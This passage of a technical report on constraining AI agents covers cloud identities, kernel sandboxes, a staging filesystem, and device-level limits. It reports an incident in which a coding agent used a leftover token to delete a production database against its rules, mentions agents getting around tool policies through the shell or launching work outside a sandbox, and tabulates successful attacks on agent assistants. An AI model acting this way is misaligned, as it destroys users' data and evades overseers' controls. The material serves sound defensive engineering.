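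A designer shouldn't rely on the MCP mark beyond the first service. If the wholesaler's publishing service runs under its own role, that role needs its own limits, and the service has to check who asked it to publish.

### Choosing an identity for the agent

An agent can act under one role for all its work, a separate session for each task, or the identity of the user it works for. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* combines all three. It puts broad limits on the role and its permissions boundary, puts limits for a particular operation on the session, and has the resource check the user's own rights.

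Giving each agent one role is the simplest option and the easiest to enforce. It works with ready-made coding assistants, where the customer can select a role but can't change how the program requests credentials. The role's limits still apply if the agent has a shell, because direct calls use the same role, provided no other credentials are available. However, the role has to cover every task the agent ever does. An agent that places orders in the morning could still place them while summarising reports in the evening. Roles also tend to accumulate permissions, because developers add one after each access error and rarely remove any.

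Using a separate session for each task gives tighter limits. AWS recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes, with a session policy specific to the task. However, whoever requests the session also chooses its policy, and AWS's sample code makes the request from the agent's own program. An agent with a shell in that environment can probably request another session without a session policy and get every permission that the role and its boundary allow. The limit is much stronger if a component outside the agent's reach, such as a credential broker, requests the session and gives the agent only the resulting credentials.

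That component also needs information about what the task requires. This is easy for a nightly report, because the task is always the same. For a task like "find out why sales fell", nobody can list the necessary files in advance, so the session policy will either block access the task needs or be almost as broad as the role. Whether authority can be narrowed during a task is a separate question.

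Passing on the user's identity suits an agent that serves many people with different rights. In the earlier salary example, the HR system could then refuse the employee's request. The logs also record whose request it was. AWS's managed MCP servers already work this way with a developer's credentials, and AWS also supports OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an agent by signing in. But when the user's identity is the only limit, the agent can do everything the user can. If a manager has the right to delete a year of reports, an injected instruction could make the agent delete them.

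User identity therefore works best as a second condition alongside the agent's role, so that an action needs both the agent's permission and the user's. The resource must be able to check both. AWS describes a gateway for agents that has its own role and passes the user's details to the services behind it for these checks.

For the wholesaler, I'd expect a dedicated role with a boundary to provide most of the protection.

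The agent works for one branch, so passing on the manager's identity would add little. Session policies are worth adding for the nightly report, because the report doesn't need permission to write orders.

### Agent identities at Google and Microsoft

Google Cloud's IAM also checks deny rules before allow rules. Its principal access boundary policies limit which resources a principal can reach, whereas AWS's permissions boundaries can also limit individual actions. Google's closest equivalent to a session policy, the Credential Access Boundary, works for cloud storage, so it would suit the reports bucket but not most other services. Google can give each agent on its own hosting platform a separate identity, which administrators can name in ordinary policies. The older practice was to use a service account, which several programs often share.

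Microsoft has given agents their own type of identity in Entra, its directory of users and applications. Administrators create agent identities from a blueprint and can set sign-in rules for agents separately from those for people. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, gives customers less freedom than AWS to write their own deny rules, but it lets them lock a resource against deletion. The lock applies to every role until somebody removes it. A lock on a storage account protects the account but not the files in it.

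Unlike AWS's marks, a separate identity for each agent also applies when the agent calls a service directly. AWS offers such identities too, for agents on its hosting service. With any of the three providers, this advantage disappears if the agent finds somebody else's credentials.

### The token in the PocketOS incident

PocketOS lost its production database this way in April 2026, as described earlier. Crane, the company's founder, gave the customer's account about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave the account of Railway, the hosting provider, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after Railway had recovered the data.

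They agree that the agent used a leftover Railway token to delete the volume that held the database, and that Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately. The project's rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

The accounts describe the token differently. Crane had created it to add and remove custom domains. He writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root". Abdelwahab writes that it was an account-scoped token, the broadest kind, and that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, down to one environment. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) agrees that the token was account-scoped and adds that it was long-lived.

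These descriptions are mostly compatible. The token was account-scoped, though its owner meant to use it only for managing domains. Crane was wrong that tokens couldn't be limited to an environment, but appears to have been right that they couldn't be limited to particular operations, since Abdelwahab lists no token type with such a limit. Railway's OAuth sign-in for outside applications does have finer permissions. Abdelwahab also concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of scope obvious.

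The agent's reason for deleting the volume is less certain. When asked afterwards, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what caused its behaviour, but the protections below don't depend on knowing the cause.

### Narrower tokens, delayed deletion and separate backups

Only a narrower token could have prevented the deletion. A token limited to the test environment would presumably have failed on a production volume. But Crane needed the token to manage domains, and if those domains belonged to the live service, even the narrowest token Railway lists would have had to cover production. A token limited to domain operations would have prevented the deletion whether or not the domains belonged to the live service, and AWS allows a role to be limited in this way.

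Delayed deletion would have made the mistake reversible. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but it didn't do the same for deletions through its programming interface, which the agent used, until after the incident. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion. With the delay in place, PocketOS could probably have undone the deletion then, and the outage might have lasted minutes instead of more than a day.

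A delay works only if somebody notices in time and the agent's credential can't shorten it. Protection flags make a service refuse deletion until somebody switches them off, so an agent's role shouldn't have permission to change them either.

Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name, so approval by text or email would be stronger, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

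Separate backups would have reduced the loss, though they wouldn't have prevented the outage. Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and that the newest one PocketOS could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored it and began rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies for disasters. Railway eventually recovered all the data, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used. With a recent backup elsewhere, PocketOS would have lost only the changes made since then and wouldn't have had to wait for Railway.

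Railway now delays deleting backups as well. It also recommends that agents use its MCP server, which has short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab claims that an agent therefore can't go rogue. That claim is too strong, because the agent in this incident called the API directly, and an old token on disk would still let an agent do so.

A backup is separate only if the agent's credentials can't delete it, wherever it is stored. The wholesaler could copy its reports every night to a second AWS account where the agent has no role, using a service that can add copies but not delete them. That account needs its own entry in the inventory.

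## Enforcing rules in the operating system

The wholesaler's retired export script contains a cloud access key. IAM can limit what the key allows but can't stop the agent from reading it. The script is an ordinary file on the agent's Linux host, so the operating system has to protect it.

### Why a rule on a path binds every program

The kernel is the core of the operating system, and ordinary programs can't reach the disk without it. To read a file, a program makes a system call with the file's path. The kernel finds the file and checks whether the program may read it before returning any data. Shell commands, Python scripts and compiled programs all go through this check.

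A tool policy in the harness restricts only the harness's own file tools, so agents could get around it through the shell in many of the 290 reports. A kernel rule on the file path applies to both the file tools and the shell.

### What each Linux mechanism can restrict

Linux offers several ways to write such rules, and most sandboxes combine two or three of them.

| Mechanism | Who sets the rule | Possible rule on the wholesaler's host | What it can't restrict |
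|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts and file permissions | The file's owner | The agent's account can't read the payroll folder | One program but not another under the same account |
| Mandatory access control | An administrator | The agent can't read the payroll folder even if its owner shares it | Connections that are harmful only after a certain read |
| Landlock | Any process, for itself and its children | The agent can write only to the reports folder | Which server a permitted port leads to |
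| System-call filter (seccomp) | Any process, for itself and its children | The agent can't load kernel modules | Individual files |
| Namespaces | Whoever starts the process | The agent has no network | Particular uses of whatever stays visible |
| eBPF on security hooks | An administrator | The agent can't open connections after reading the price list | Harmful text in a permitted file |

The simplest measure is to give the agent its own user account. Every process runs under an account, and every file has an owner who decides which accounts may read, write or run it. A coding agent usually runs under its developer's account, so it can read the developer's keys. Even with its own account, the agent shouldn't own the files that a rule protects, because an owner can change their permissions. The administrator account, root, skips most of these checks.

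Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets rules that a file's owner can't relax. Linux supports this through Linux Security Modules (LSM), a set of hooks in the kernel. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026), which borrows the design for language models, explains that each hook sits just before the kernel accesses an internal object such as a file, because a check at the system-call boundary may miss the context of the decision. When the hook runs, the kernel has already worked out which file the path leads to, so a symbolic link with an innocent name doesn't hide its target.

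Landlock lets a process without administrator rights restrict itself, which suits a developer's laptop. Salaün (2026) explains in *Landlock* that all the process's future children inherit the restrictions and that no process can remove them. A process can only add more, up to 16 layers, and every layer must permit an access. Landlock's network rules are based on ports, so an agent allowed to connect to the usual port for web traffic can connect to any web server.

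Landlock's coverage also depends on the kernel version. Early versions could forbid writing to a file but not emptying it, and rules for UDP, one of the two main transport protocols, came much later than those for TCP. Salaün recommends that programs drop any rules the running kernel doesn't support, so that users get as much protection as it allows. That is sensible for a photo viewer, but an agent's policy can then be weaker on an older host without anyone noticing. The sandbox for agent code in *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) instead won't start if the kernel's Landlock version is too old.

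A seccomp filter can check only the number of a system call and its raw arguments. For a file path, the argument is the address in memory where the path is stored, and the filter can't follow that address. This restriction is deliberate, because a program could otherwise change the path after the check and before its use. Seccomp can therefore block whole kinds of requests but can't protect a particular file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox."

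Namespaces give a process its own view of the system, for example with different folders or no network connection. Containers are built from them. Salaün notes that they weren't designed for access control and lack fine-grained rules, so they work best alongside another mechanism. *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation* (2026) describes a setup where Landlock confines an agent's writes to a workspace, while a network namespace removes its outgoing connections. Among the harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared, Codex and Cursor use Landlock, Claude Code and Copilot use a namespace tool called Bubblewrap, and Gemini CLI uses Docker containers.

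With eBPF, an administrator can load small programs into a running kernel. The kernel first analyses each program and rejects it unless the analysis establishes, among other things, that the program's memory accesses are valid (*Agent-Warden*, 2026). A program attached to an LSM hook can block an operation before it completes, but at most other points a program can only observe (*Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF*, 2026). Buyers should ask where a product's programs attach, because a product that "uses eBPF" may only raise alerts.

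These programs can also store information between events, so they can enforce rules about sequences of events. *ContractWarden* (2026) gives the example of restricting outgoing traffic once a process has read a particular file, and notes that seccomp, AppArmor (a mandatory access control system) and Landlock don't automatically express such a rule. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *LSM BPF Programs*, only privileged users can attach programs to the security hooks. The agent must not have that privilege, because it could probably detach the programs too.

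### Processes that start outside the sandbox

A process's children inherit its Landlock and seccomp restrictions. The inventory of the wholesaler's host included a leftover remote-login key and a job scheduler with administrator rights. If the agent submits a job, the scheduler starts it, so the job inherits the scheduler's restrictions instead of the agent's. If the agent opens a new remote login, that session doesn't inherit the agent's restrictions either. In both cases, the agent can run work outside its sandbox without breaking the sandbox.

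Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, ran into a version of this problem while monitoring agents with eBPF. When an agent launched a container, a background service created the new processes under a different parent, so a monitor attached only to the agent's process could miss them. The researchers extended the monitor to cover child processes and container commands. The wholesaler can instead take away the key and the permission to submit jobs.

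All of these mechanisms rely on the kernel. Wang and Zheng state that Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel vulnerabilities, and they recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on shared hardware. Some designs don't trust the host's operating system and enforce limits beneath it.

### How YoloFS handles writes and reads

Path rules are limited in practice because nobody can list in advance every file an agent will need. To address this, Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits on top of the existing one. The agent's commands use YoloFS instead of the real filesystem and cannot reach the files underneath.

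YoloFS lets most changes go ahead but keeps them provisional, which the paper calls staging. When the agent first writes to an existing file, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and changes only the copy. A tree in memory records whether each path now leads to a stored copy, to another place in the real filesystem, or to nothing because the agent deleted the file. The agent sees its changes as if they had happened, while the real files stay as they were. Renaming a file changes only the tree, so YoloFS doesn't have to copy the file, even if it's large. When the work is finished, the user reviews the changes and commits or discards them. The kernel rejects any attempt by the agent to commit.

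By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. A journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

For sensitive paths, the user chooses a policy: allow, read-only, deny, ask before any access, or ask before writing. A policy on a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific one applies. When a policy requires asking, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can answer once or set a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the access. The agent can't answer its own questions, and no policy gives it more access than the user's account already has.

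### A build with a malicious dependency

In the paper's example, an agent compiles a project that includes a malicious dependency. The build command looks routine, but the dependency's build script tries to read the user's SSH key, which can give access to other machines. The script also tries to change the user's shell configuration, which takes effect whenever the user opens a terminal.

YoloFS asks the user by default before a program accesses the home directory, so it stops the script before it receives any part of the key, and the user denies the request. The changes the script does make, including an edit to the shell configuration, go into staging. After the command, the agent learns of the denied access and the staged changes, recognises the attack, returns to the previous snapshot and tries a different dependency.

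This works because the user gives the right answer. Ordinary builds also read settings and caches in the home directory, so the user may well be asked about the key after several harmless requests. If the user approves access to the key out of habit, the script can send it to an attacker at once. Discarding the session undoes the staged writes, but it can't take the key back. Known secrets should therefore have a fixed "deny" policy from the start.

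### How well YoloFS worked

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some were short readable scripts, and others were compiled programs without source. The agent was Claude Code with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its prompt didn't include an instruction to look for damage.

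Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but treated them as part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. The changes in those three tasks stayed in staging, where the user could still reject them.

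The real files were therefore safe in all 11 tasks, but in three of them, pressing "commit" would have applied harmful changes to those files. The study didn't test whether people catch such changes in review. The projects were also tiny, between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out in the summary. After a large build that touches thousands of files, the agent and the user would both find a single wrongful deletion much harder to spot.

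A second test measured how often the agent interrupted the user. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project folder.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

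YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions without reducing its success. It issued no prompts for work inside the project and about one per task for work outside it. Codex interrupted as rarely because it prompts only when a command has to run outside its sandbox. The count excludes the extra work of YoloFS's final review. A program answered every prompt with "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again", so the test measured the number of prompts but not how well people would answer them.

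Questions about paths do have an advantage that should carry over to real use, since a decision about a path covers every later command that touches it. Codex sometimes wrote commands of up to 330 characters for a simple edit, and a lasting approval for such a command is either so broad that it covers any edit or so specific that it never applies again.

YoloFS is almost as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem. It read and wrote a large staged file at speeds within 2% of Ext4's. OverlayFS, the layered filesystem in Linux, was up to 23% slower than Ext4 in the same test and couldn't go beyond about 50 snapshots. In a realistic job of editing and rebuilding the Linux kernel, YoloFS took as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

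YoloFS controls only files, so discarding a session doesn't cancel an order the wholesaler's agent has placed. Staging also works poorly for unattended tasks. The agent can't commit its own nightly report, which stays out of the real folder until a person or another trusted program commits it.

### Restricting the network below the harness

Because YoloFS can't stop a program from sending away what it has read, the host also needs rules on network traffic. Sandlock can split a job into stages that pass data along a pipe. One stage can read private files but has no network access, and another has network access but can't open those files. The kernel enforces this separation even if an injected instruction takes over one stage. Wang and Zheng caution that Sandlock doesn't check the data passing through the pipe, so a compromised first stage can still pass a secret to the second.

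A larger system needs to control traffic between agents on different machines. *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the games company Roblox, proposes a guard that does this. Each agent runs in a virtual machine, and eBPF programs at its boundary redirect all incoming and outgoing traffic to the guard, which runs in a separate virtual machine on the same host. The agent's code opens connections in the usual way, and traffic still reaches the guard if the code bypasses the harness.

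The guards on the two machines then set up an encrypted connection using TLS 1.3, the current standard for web traffic. Before any of the agent's data passes, they derive a value that belongs to this connection alone:

*cb* = Exporter(*TLS session*, *label*, *context*)

The context contains a fresh random number, the intended recipient and the permissions the sender requests. The receiving side returns hardware-backed evidence of the software it is running, tied to a hash of *cb*. A verifier checks the evidence and issues a short-lived "scope token" listing the permissions. The receiving guard checks the token's permissions, recipient, expiry time and connection, and only then passes the decrypted data to its agent. Somebody who copies the token can't use it on another connection, because that connection produces a different *cb*.

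This would make a gateway hard to avoid, addressing the main weakness of the gateways described earlier. But Grimlock is a short workshop paper and reports no measurements of speed or of attempts to bypass the guard. The protocol also needs a guard at both ends, and the wholesaler's cold-room controller doesn't have one. An agent with a valid token can still send the wrong file to a permitted recipient.

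Sandlock gives a rough idea of how much delay such a guard might add. When its supervisor, a separate program outside the sandbox, handled every message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. Agents spend far longer than that waiting for a model's response. Rules that depend only on TCP ports added no delay per message, since the kernel applies them through Landlock.

### Which agents use these mechanisms

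Pirch and colleagues argue that an agent system should treat its model the way an operating system treats a user, who may be careless or deceived. They compare the program that runs the agent to the kernel, tools to system calls, and the model's context to memory. An operating system checks a user's requests with higher privileges than the user has. Many current agents are weaker in this respect because they often run the model's loop, the tools and the file checks with the same privileges.

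The researchers examined four open-source assistants that run on the user's machine and can install third-party skills. OpenClaw, the best known, has no sandbox by default. IronClaw runs tools in a WebAssembly sandbox that limits them to a workspace and a list of web addresses, but tools called through an MCP server are exempt. Nanobot has a small core and offers a sandbox on Linux, which the researchers switched on. NemoClaw runs all of OpenClaw in a container and filters its network traffic.

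The researchers ran up to 16 attacks on each, with up to three attempts per attack. The table shows how many succeeded out of those that applied.

| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
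| Network | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |

The three assistants with a sandbox blocked most of the attacks on the host's files and credentials, but none of them stopped one user from extracting another user's data. NemoClaw's container protects the host from the agent, but both users' sessions run inside that container, and the kernel can't separate them unless they run as separate processes with different permissions. A company that wants an assistant for several people should probably run a separate instance for each person.

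These results mostly reflect default settings in spring 2026, and the researchers excluded coding agents because those have tighter controls. They mainly used Qwen3.5, but got broadly similar results when they repeated the attacks on IronClaw with two other models. This fits their view that the weaknesses lie in the software around the model.

### Fixed rules and rules that change during the work

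Fixed rules are easier to verify, but somebody has to know beforehand what the task requires, as with session policies in the cloud. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often written rules contain enough information to be enforced. The study extracted 1,127 rules about things a computer can observe, such as commands and file contents, from the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. Only 26.4% were complete as written. Another 64.2% needed details about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite", and 9.4% needed details about the current task.

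The problem is probably smaller for security than these figures suggest. Many of the rules concern coding practice, and the wholesaler knows where its payroll folder is before the agent starts.

ActPlane lets the agent fill in the missing details and then enforces the resulting rules with eBPF. A privileged process loads the owner's rules before the agent starts. The agent can add stricter rules but can't weaken the owner's, so an attacker who controls the agent can at most remove the restrictions the agent would have placed on itself. When ActPlane blocks something, it tells the agent which rule applied and how to comply. Ordinary kernel refusals give only an error code, which Zheng and colleagues say confuses agents.

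In one test with 361 personal-assistant tasks, an agent wrote safety rules, which ActPlane loaded as fixed rules before each task. The rules prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. ActPlane added 1.9% overhead to agent work and at most 8.4% to building the Linux kernel. Its rules about files and connections are harder to avoid than its rules that name a program, which have the same weakness as command filters.

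Sandlock can tighten rules partway through a job. For example, installing packages requires the network, but running the tests afterwards usually doesn't, so Sandlock can remove network access when the tests start. It adds about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, so it is practical to confine every command separately.

Tightening a rule is safe to automate, because a manipulated agent gains nothing from having less access. Loosening a rule should require a decision from outside the agent, as in YoloFS, though the user making that decision may be tired. Never loosening rules is also risky, because people whose work is blocked often switch off the whole sandbox, as the earlier reports showed, and that is much more dangerous than approving one path.

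The wholesaler should permanently deny the agent access to the payroll folder, the old export script and the files that hold the agent's rules. It can allow writes to the reports folder and have YoloFS ask about other paths while the manager is at work. The nightly report needs all its permissions in advance because it runs at three in the morning, when nobody is there to answer and every request would be refused.

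## Enforcing limits in device firmware and controllers

The cold-room controller can restrict both the agent and the wholesaler's maintenance contractor. Rules on the agent's Linux host don't restrict the contractor, whose app reaches the controller from a phone. The controller is a small computer that reads the temperature sensor and switches the compressor on and off, using a stored program called firmware. The agent's tool, the contractor's app, a script and the front-panel buttons can only send requests to the firmware. If the firmware rejects a temperature of −10 °C, none of them can set it, whatever password or network path they use.

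This holds only while nothing else drives the compressor and nobody can change the firmware or its settings.

### Four requests in one morning

The wholesaler's controller accepts set points (target temperatures) from −25 to −18 °C, and at most one change every 30 minutes.

| Time | Requested set point | Time since last accepted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | −22 °C | Over 30 minutes | Accepted |
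| 08:10 | −19 °C | 10 minutes | Refused, too soon |
| 08:40 | −10 °C | 40 minutes | Refused, out of range |
| 09:00 | −18 °C | 60 minutes | Accepted |

The 30 minutes run from the last accepted change. If refused requests also restarted the timer, the 08:40 request would have blocked the 09:00 one, and a faulty client that kept requesting −10 °C could stop everyone else from adjusting the room's temperature.

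The limits allow the last request even if it would damage the stock. Suppose the morning's delivery was ice cream that must be kept at −22 °C, according to its supplier. The controller has no record of the stock, so it accepts −18 °C and the ice cream softens. If the manager notices at 09:05 and tries to go back to −22 °C, the controller refuses until 09:30, because the limit on changes also applies to corrections. A better rule would accept a colder setting at any time, down to −25 °C, and limit only how often the setting can get warmer.

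Even the original rule permits 48 changes a day, so an agent could alternate between −25 and −18 °C around the clock without breaking it. The set point is also only a target, and if the door is propped open, the room can warm up while the set point stays at −22 °C. The wholesaler therefore also needs an alarm on the measured temperature.

Real controllers have similar ranges. Danfoss' *AK-CC 250A Instructions* (2014) lists a preset of −22 °C for freezer rooms, which users can adjust only between −24 and −20 °C. These bounds are also settings, and a Danfoss *User Guide* suggests lowering the maximum so that nobody can set too warm a temperature. A client that can write those settings can also raise the maximum.

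Some controllers can adjust to the type of product stored if a person supplies that information. The controller in Danfoss' *AK-CC 525A* (2016) is designed for appliances that hold different products at different times. An electrical signal switches it between two thermostat settings, and the alarm limits change with the setting. If somebody forgets to change the setting when ice cream arrives, both the thermostat setting and the alarm limits will be wrong.

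### Interlocks and separate safety systems

An interlock blocks one action while some other condition holds. For example, a cold room's controller might keep the fans off while the door is open. Interlocks can enforce rules about combinations of states, which a range limit on a single value can't, but they depend on their sensors. If the door switch sticks in the "closed" position, the fans can run with the door open.

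*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin et al., 2026) draws on agents that help run X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. It recommends treating such an agent as a fallible operator, never as a safety controller. It also recommends enforcing limits on travel, speed, acceleration, exposure and command rate in the firmware or the control system wherever possible, and otherwise in tool code that contains no model. The paper suggests adding a gateway in the control system that gives agents read-only access by default. Even a skill that opens its own connection from the agent's host would have to go through this gateway.

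Two well-behaved clients can also conflict. Du and colleagues want every client that can move an instrument to share one lock, placed at the last point their commands all pass through before the hardware. Their laboratory's queue server runs one operation at a time, but a program that connects directly to the control system bypasses the queue. At the wholesaler, a lock in the ordering agent's harness likewise wouldn't apply to the contractor's app.

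Industrial robots have had formal safety rules for years. ISO (2025) published the third edition of its robot safety standard, ISO 10218-1, in February 2025. According to ANSI, the US standards body, the new edition clarifies the requirements for functional safety, meaning how dependably the protective functions must work, and adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect robot safety. ANSI says the US version replaces one from 2012. IDEC, a maker of industrial controls, lists a section of the standard on local control, remote control and a single point of control. With a single point of control, no other station can start a robot while a technician has it under local control, and an agent would count as another station.

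Process plants such as refineries go further and separate protection from ordinary control. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for this field, a safety instrumented system has sensors, logic and valves that bring the process to a safe state when the ordinary controls fail to. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum, in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, present this separation as a way to limit complexity. The separation serves the same purpose as Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to test completely. The program that optimises production can be as complicated as it needs to be, because the shutdown doesn't depend on it.

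### The Simplex design

A fixed range on commands can be too crude. Suppose the wholesaler wants an energy-saving program, perhaps one an agent wrote, to switch the compressor directly and avoid hours when electricity is expensive. Switching the compressor off is fine at −22 °C but not at −15 °C, so the check has to account for the state the command will lead to.

The Simplex architecture enforces limits in a controller. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presents it as a way for engineers to replace control software while a plant is running, even if the new software has errors. The paper divides a plant's states into three classes. Operational states are those the job requires, mishap states involve damage or injury, and hazardous states lie between the two. If the plant needs a safety controller, engineers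 put that controller in a unit that handles all communication between the application software and everything else, which may include the devices, so the unit can hold the application in a safe state.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a later paper by Sha, describes the rule for accepting commands. The system rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts every other command without requiring proof that it is correct. One of Sha's examples is an infusion pump that lets a patient request morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Much the same is true of a language model, so a device that takes commands from one has to be safe whatever the model sends.

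One version of the test, which *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) summarises, asks what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safety controller ran from then on. For the cold room, let *T* be the present temperature, *w* the fastest rate at which the room can warm, *Δ* the time between decisions, *d* the delay before renewed cooling takes effect, and *T*max the warmest temperature allowed. The energy-saving program keeps control if

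*T* + *w*(*Δ* + *d*) ≤ *T*max

Suppose the air in a cold room must stay at or below −15 °C. The room warms by at most 0.1 °C a minute, the system decides every 5 minutes, and cooling takes 10 minutes to work. The room could therefore warm by 1.5 °C before cooling takes effect, so the program keeps control only up to −16.5 °C. Above that, a plain thermostat takes over and runs the compressor. At −17 °C, the program can leave the compressor off for another interval because the room would reach −15.5 °C at worst.

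The weak point is the value of *w*, because a proof that the code follows the formula wouldn't show that this value is right. If the door is open on a hot day and the room warms by 0.3 °C a minute, switching at −16.5 °C could be too late, and the air could reach −12 °C.

The safety controller has to suit the machine. A cold room's controller can simply cool the room, but an aircraft's can't stop the plane in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, whose safety controller automatically performs a fixed roll and pull-up to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's control laws. According to Sha, the aircraft should stay within the range the simpler one can handle.

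Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works despite the faults the designer has assumed. Putting both parts on one processor makes the first two requirements harder to meet. *S3A* (2012) describes a version with the safety controller and the decision logic on a separate chip, and uses it against malware in the complex controller. Malware is closer to the problem of a manipulated agent than the programming errors that the original design dealt with.

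*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the runtime layer for systems that include language models, with limits set by earlier testing and verification. The paper is a research agenda, so it shows interest in the approach but not that it works.

### Agents in charge of laboratory machines

Evidence on agents that control physical devices is thin. The most detailed accounts come from laboratories, and they cover few machines.

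In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) let an agent write recipes for a machine that coats glass with alternating layers of metal and carbon, each a few nanometres thick. The machine's control application enforces the limits, and its interlocks apply equally to commands from the agent and commands a person enters at the machine. A separate controller runs the vacuum system, and the workstation that carries out the recipes can read its state but can't command it.

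The experiment also showed how wrong a permitted action can be. Using the calibration figures it had received, the agent produced a mirror whose repeating layers differed from the target thickness by 20%, when the acceptable limit was 3%. The recipe was valid and the machine was never in danger. After two rounds of measurement and correction, the difference fell to 0.79%. This improvement came from measurements of the finished mirrors, not from the interlocks. People recorded the measurements, and a separate, supervising language model passed them to the agent.

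The control application reports success as soon as it accepts a request. If an interlock later refuses the request, the refusal appears only in the event log. One wrongly formatted command to a power supply was lost without being logged, so the caller believed the supply was on. An abort command returns long before the shutdown finishes, which takes about 30 seconds. Penkov and colleagues therefore have the agent check the machine's state after each command. The wholesaler's agent should likewise read the set point back before it reports a change.

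The control application does not enforce some of the laboratory's rules. Limits on how fast the power may rise, for example, exist only as written policy that the operator applies. Nobody has deliberately tried to break the safety layer, and the results come from four scored coatings on one machine.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, instead enforce the limits before a program reaches the hardware. Their agent writes control programs for a trapped-ion experiment. A filter first screens each program's text, then runs the program in a simulator and compares every hardware operation with the limits for that device. If all of them pass, the filter issues a token for that exact program. Operations on devices without listed limits go to a person.

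This design lets the agent write new experiments without risking the apparatus on each attempt, but the filter has to predict what the program will do. When a program's later steps depend on a measurement, the simulator follows only one path, so automatic approval doesn't show that the other paths are safe. A range check in the device would apply on every path, because it checks the value the device actually receives. The filter also stores approved programs, so somebody has to cancel old approvals by hand after tightening a limit. Penkov and colleagues note that the screening of program text could be evaded in adversarial tests.

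Wang and colleagues withhold the most hazardous equipment from the agent. The oven that supplies atoms to the trap has its own power supply, and the agent has no interface to it. Withholding a device is better than any limit when the agent doesn't need it.

Very small devices may have little room for checks. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) puts range and permission checks in a bridge program on a nearby computer and keeps the device's firmware under 16 kilobytes. The bridge added almost no delay, with a median response of 15.60 milliseconds against 15.59 for a comparable design. But the bridge is the only trust boundary, so a client that reaches the device another way avoids the range checks. It seems worth repeating those checks in the firmware, since most firmware would have room for a comparison of two numbers.

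A hobby project described in the forum post *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation* checks a model's proposed actions against declared limits and leaves the device's own safety function running beneath it. Its developer, Julio, has tried it on a small robot, a television and a robot vacuum. In a reply, another developer reported that rewording an instruction pushed a robot's learned behaviour out of its safe range in 44 of 50 paired trials, though the instructions looked harmless. Both posts describe the developers' own tests. The results are consistent with the case for checking the action instead of the text, but the best evidence for limits in the device still comes from decades of ordinary industrial control.

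### Airlock and the firmware beneath a virtual machine

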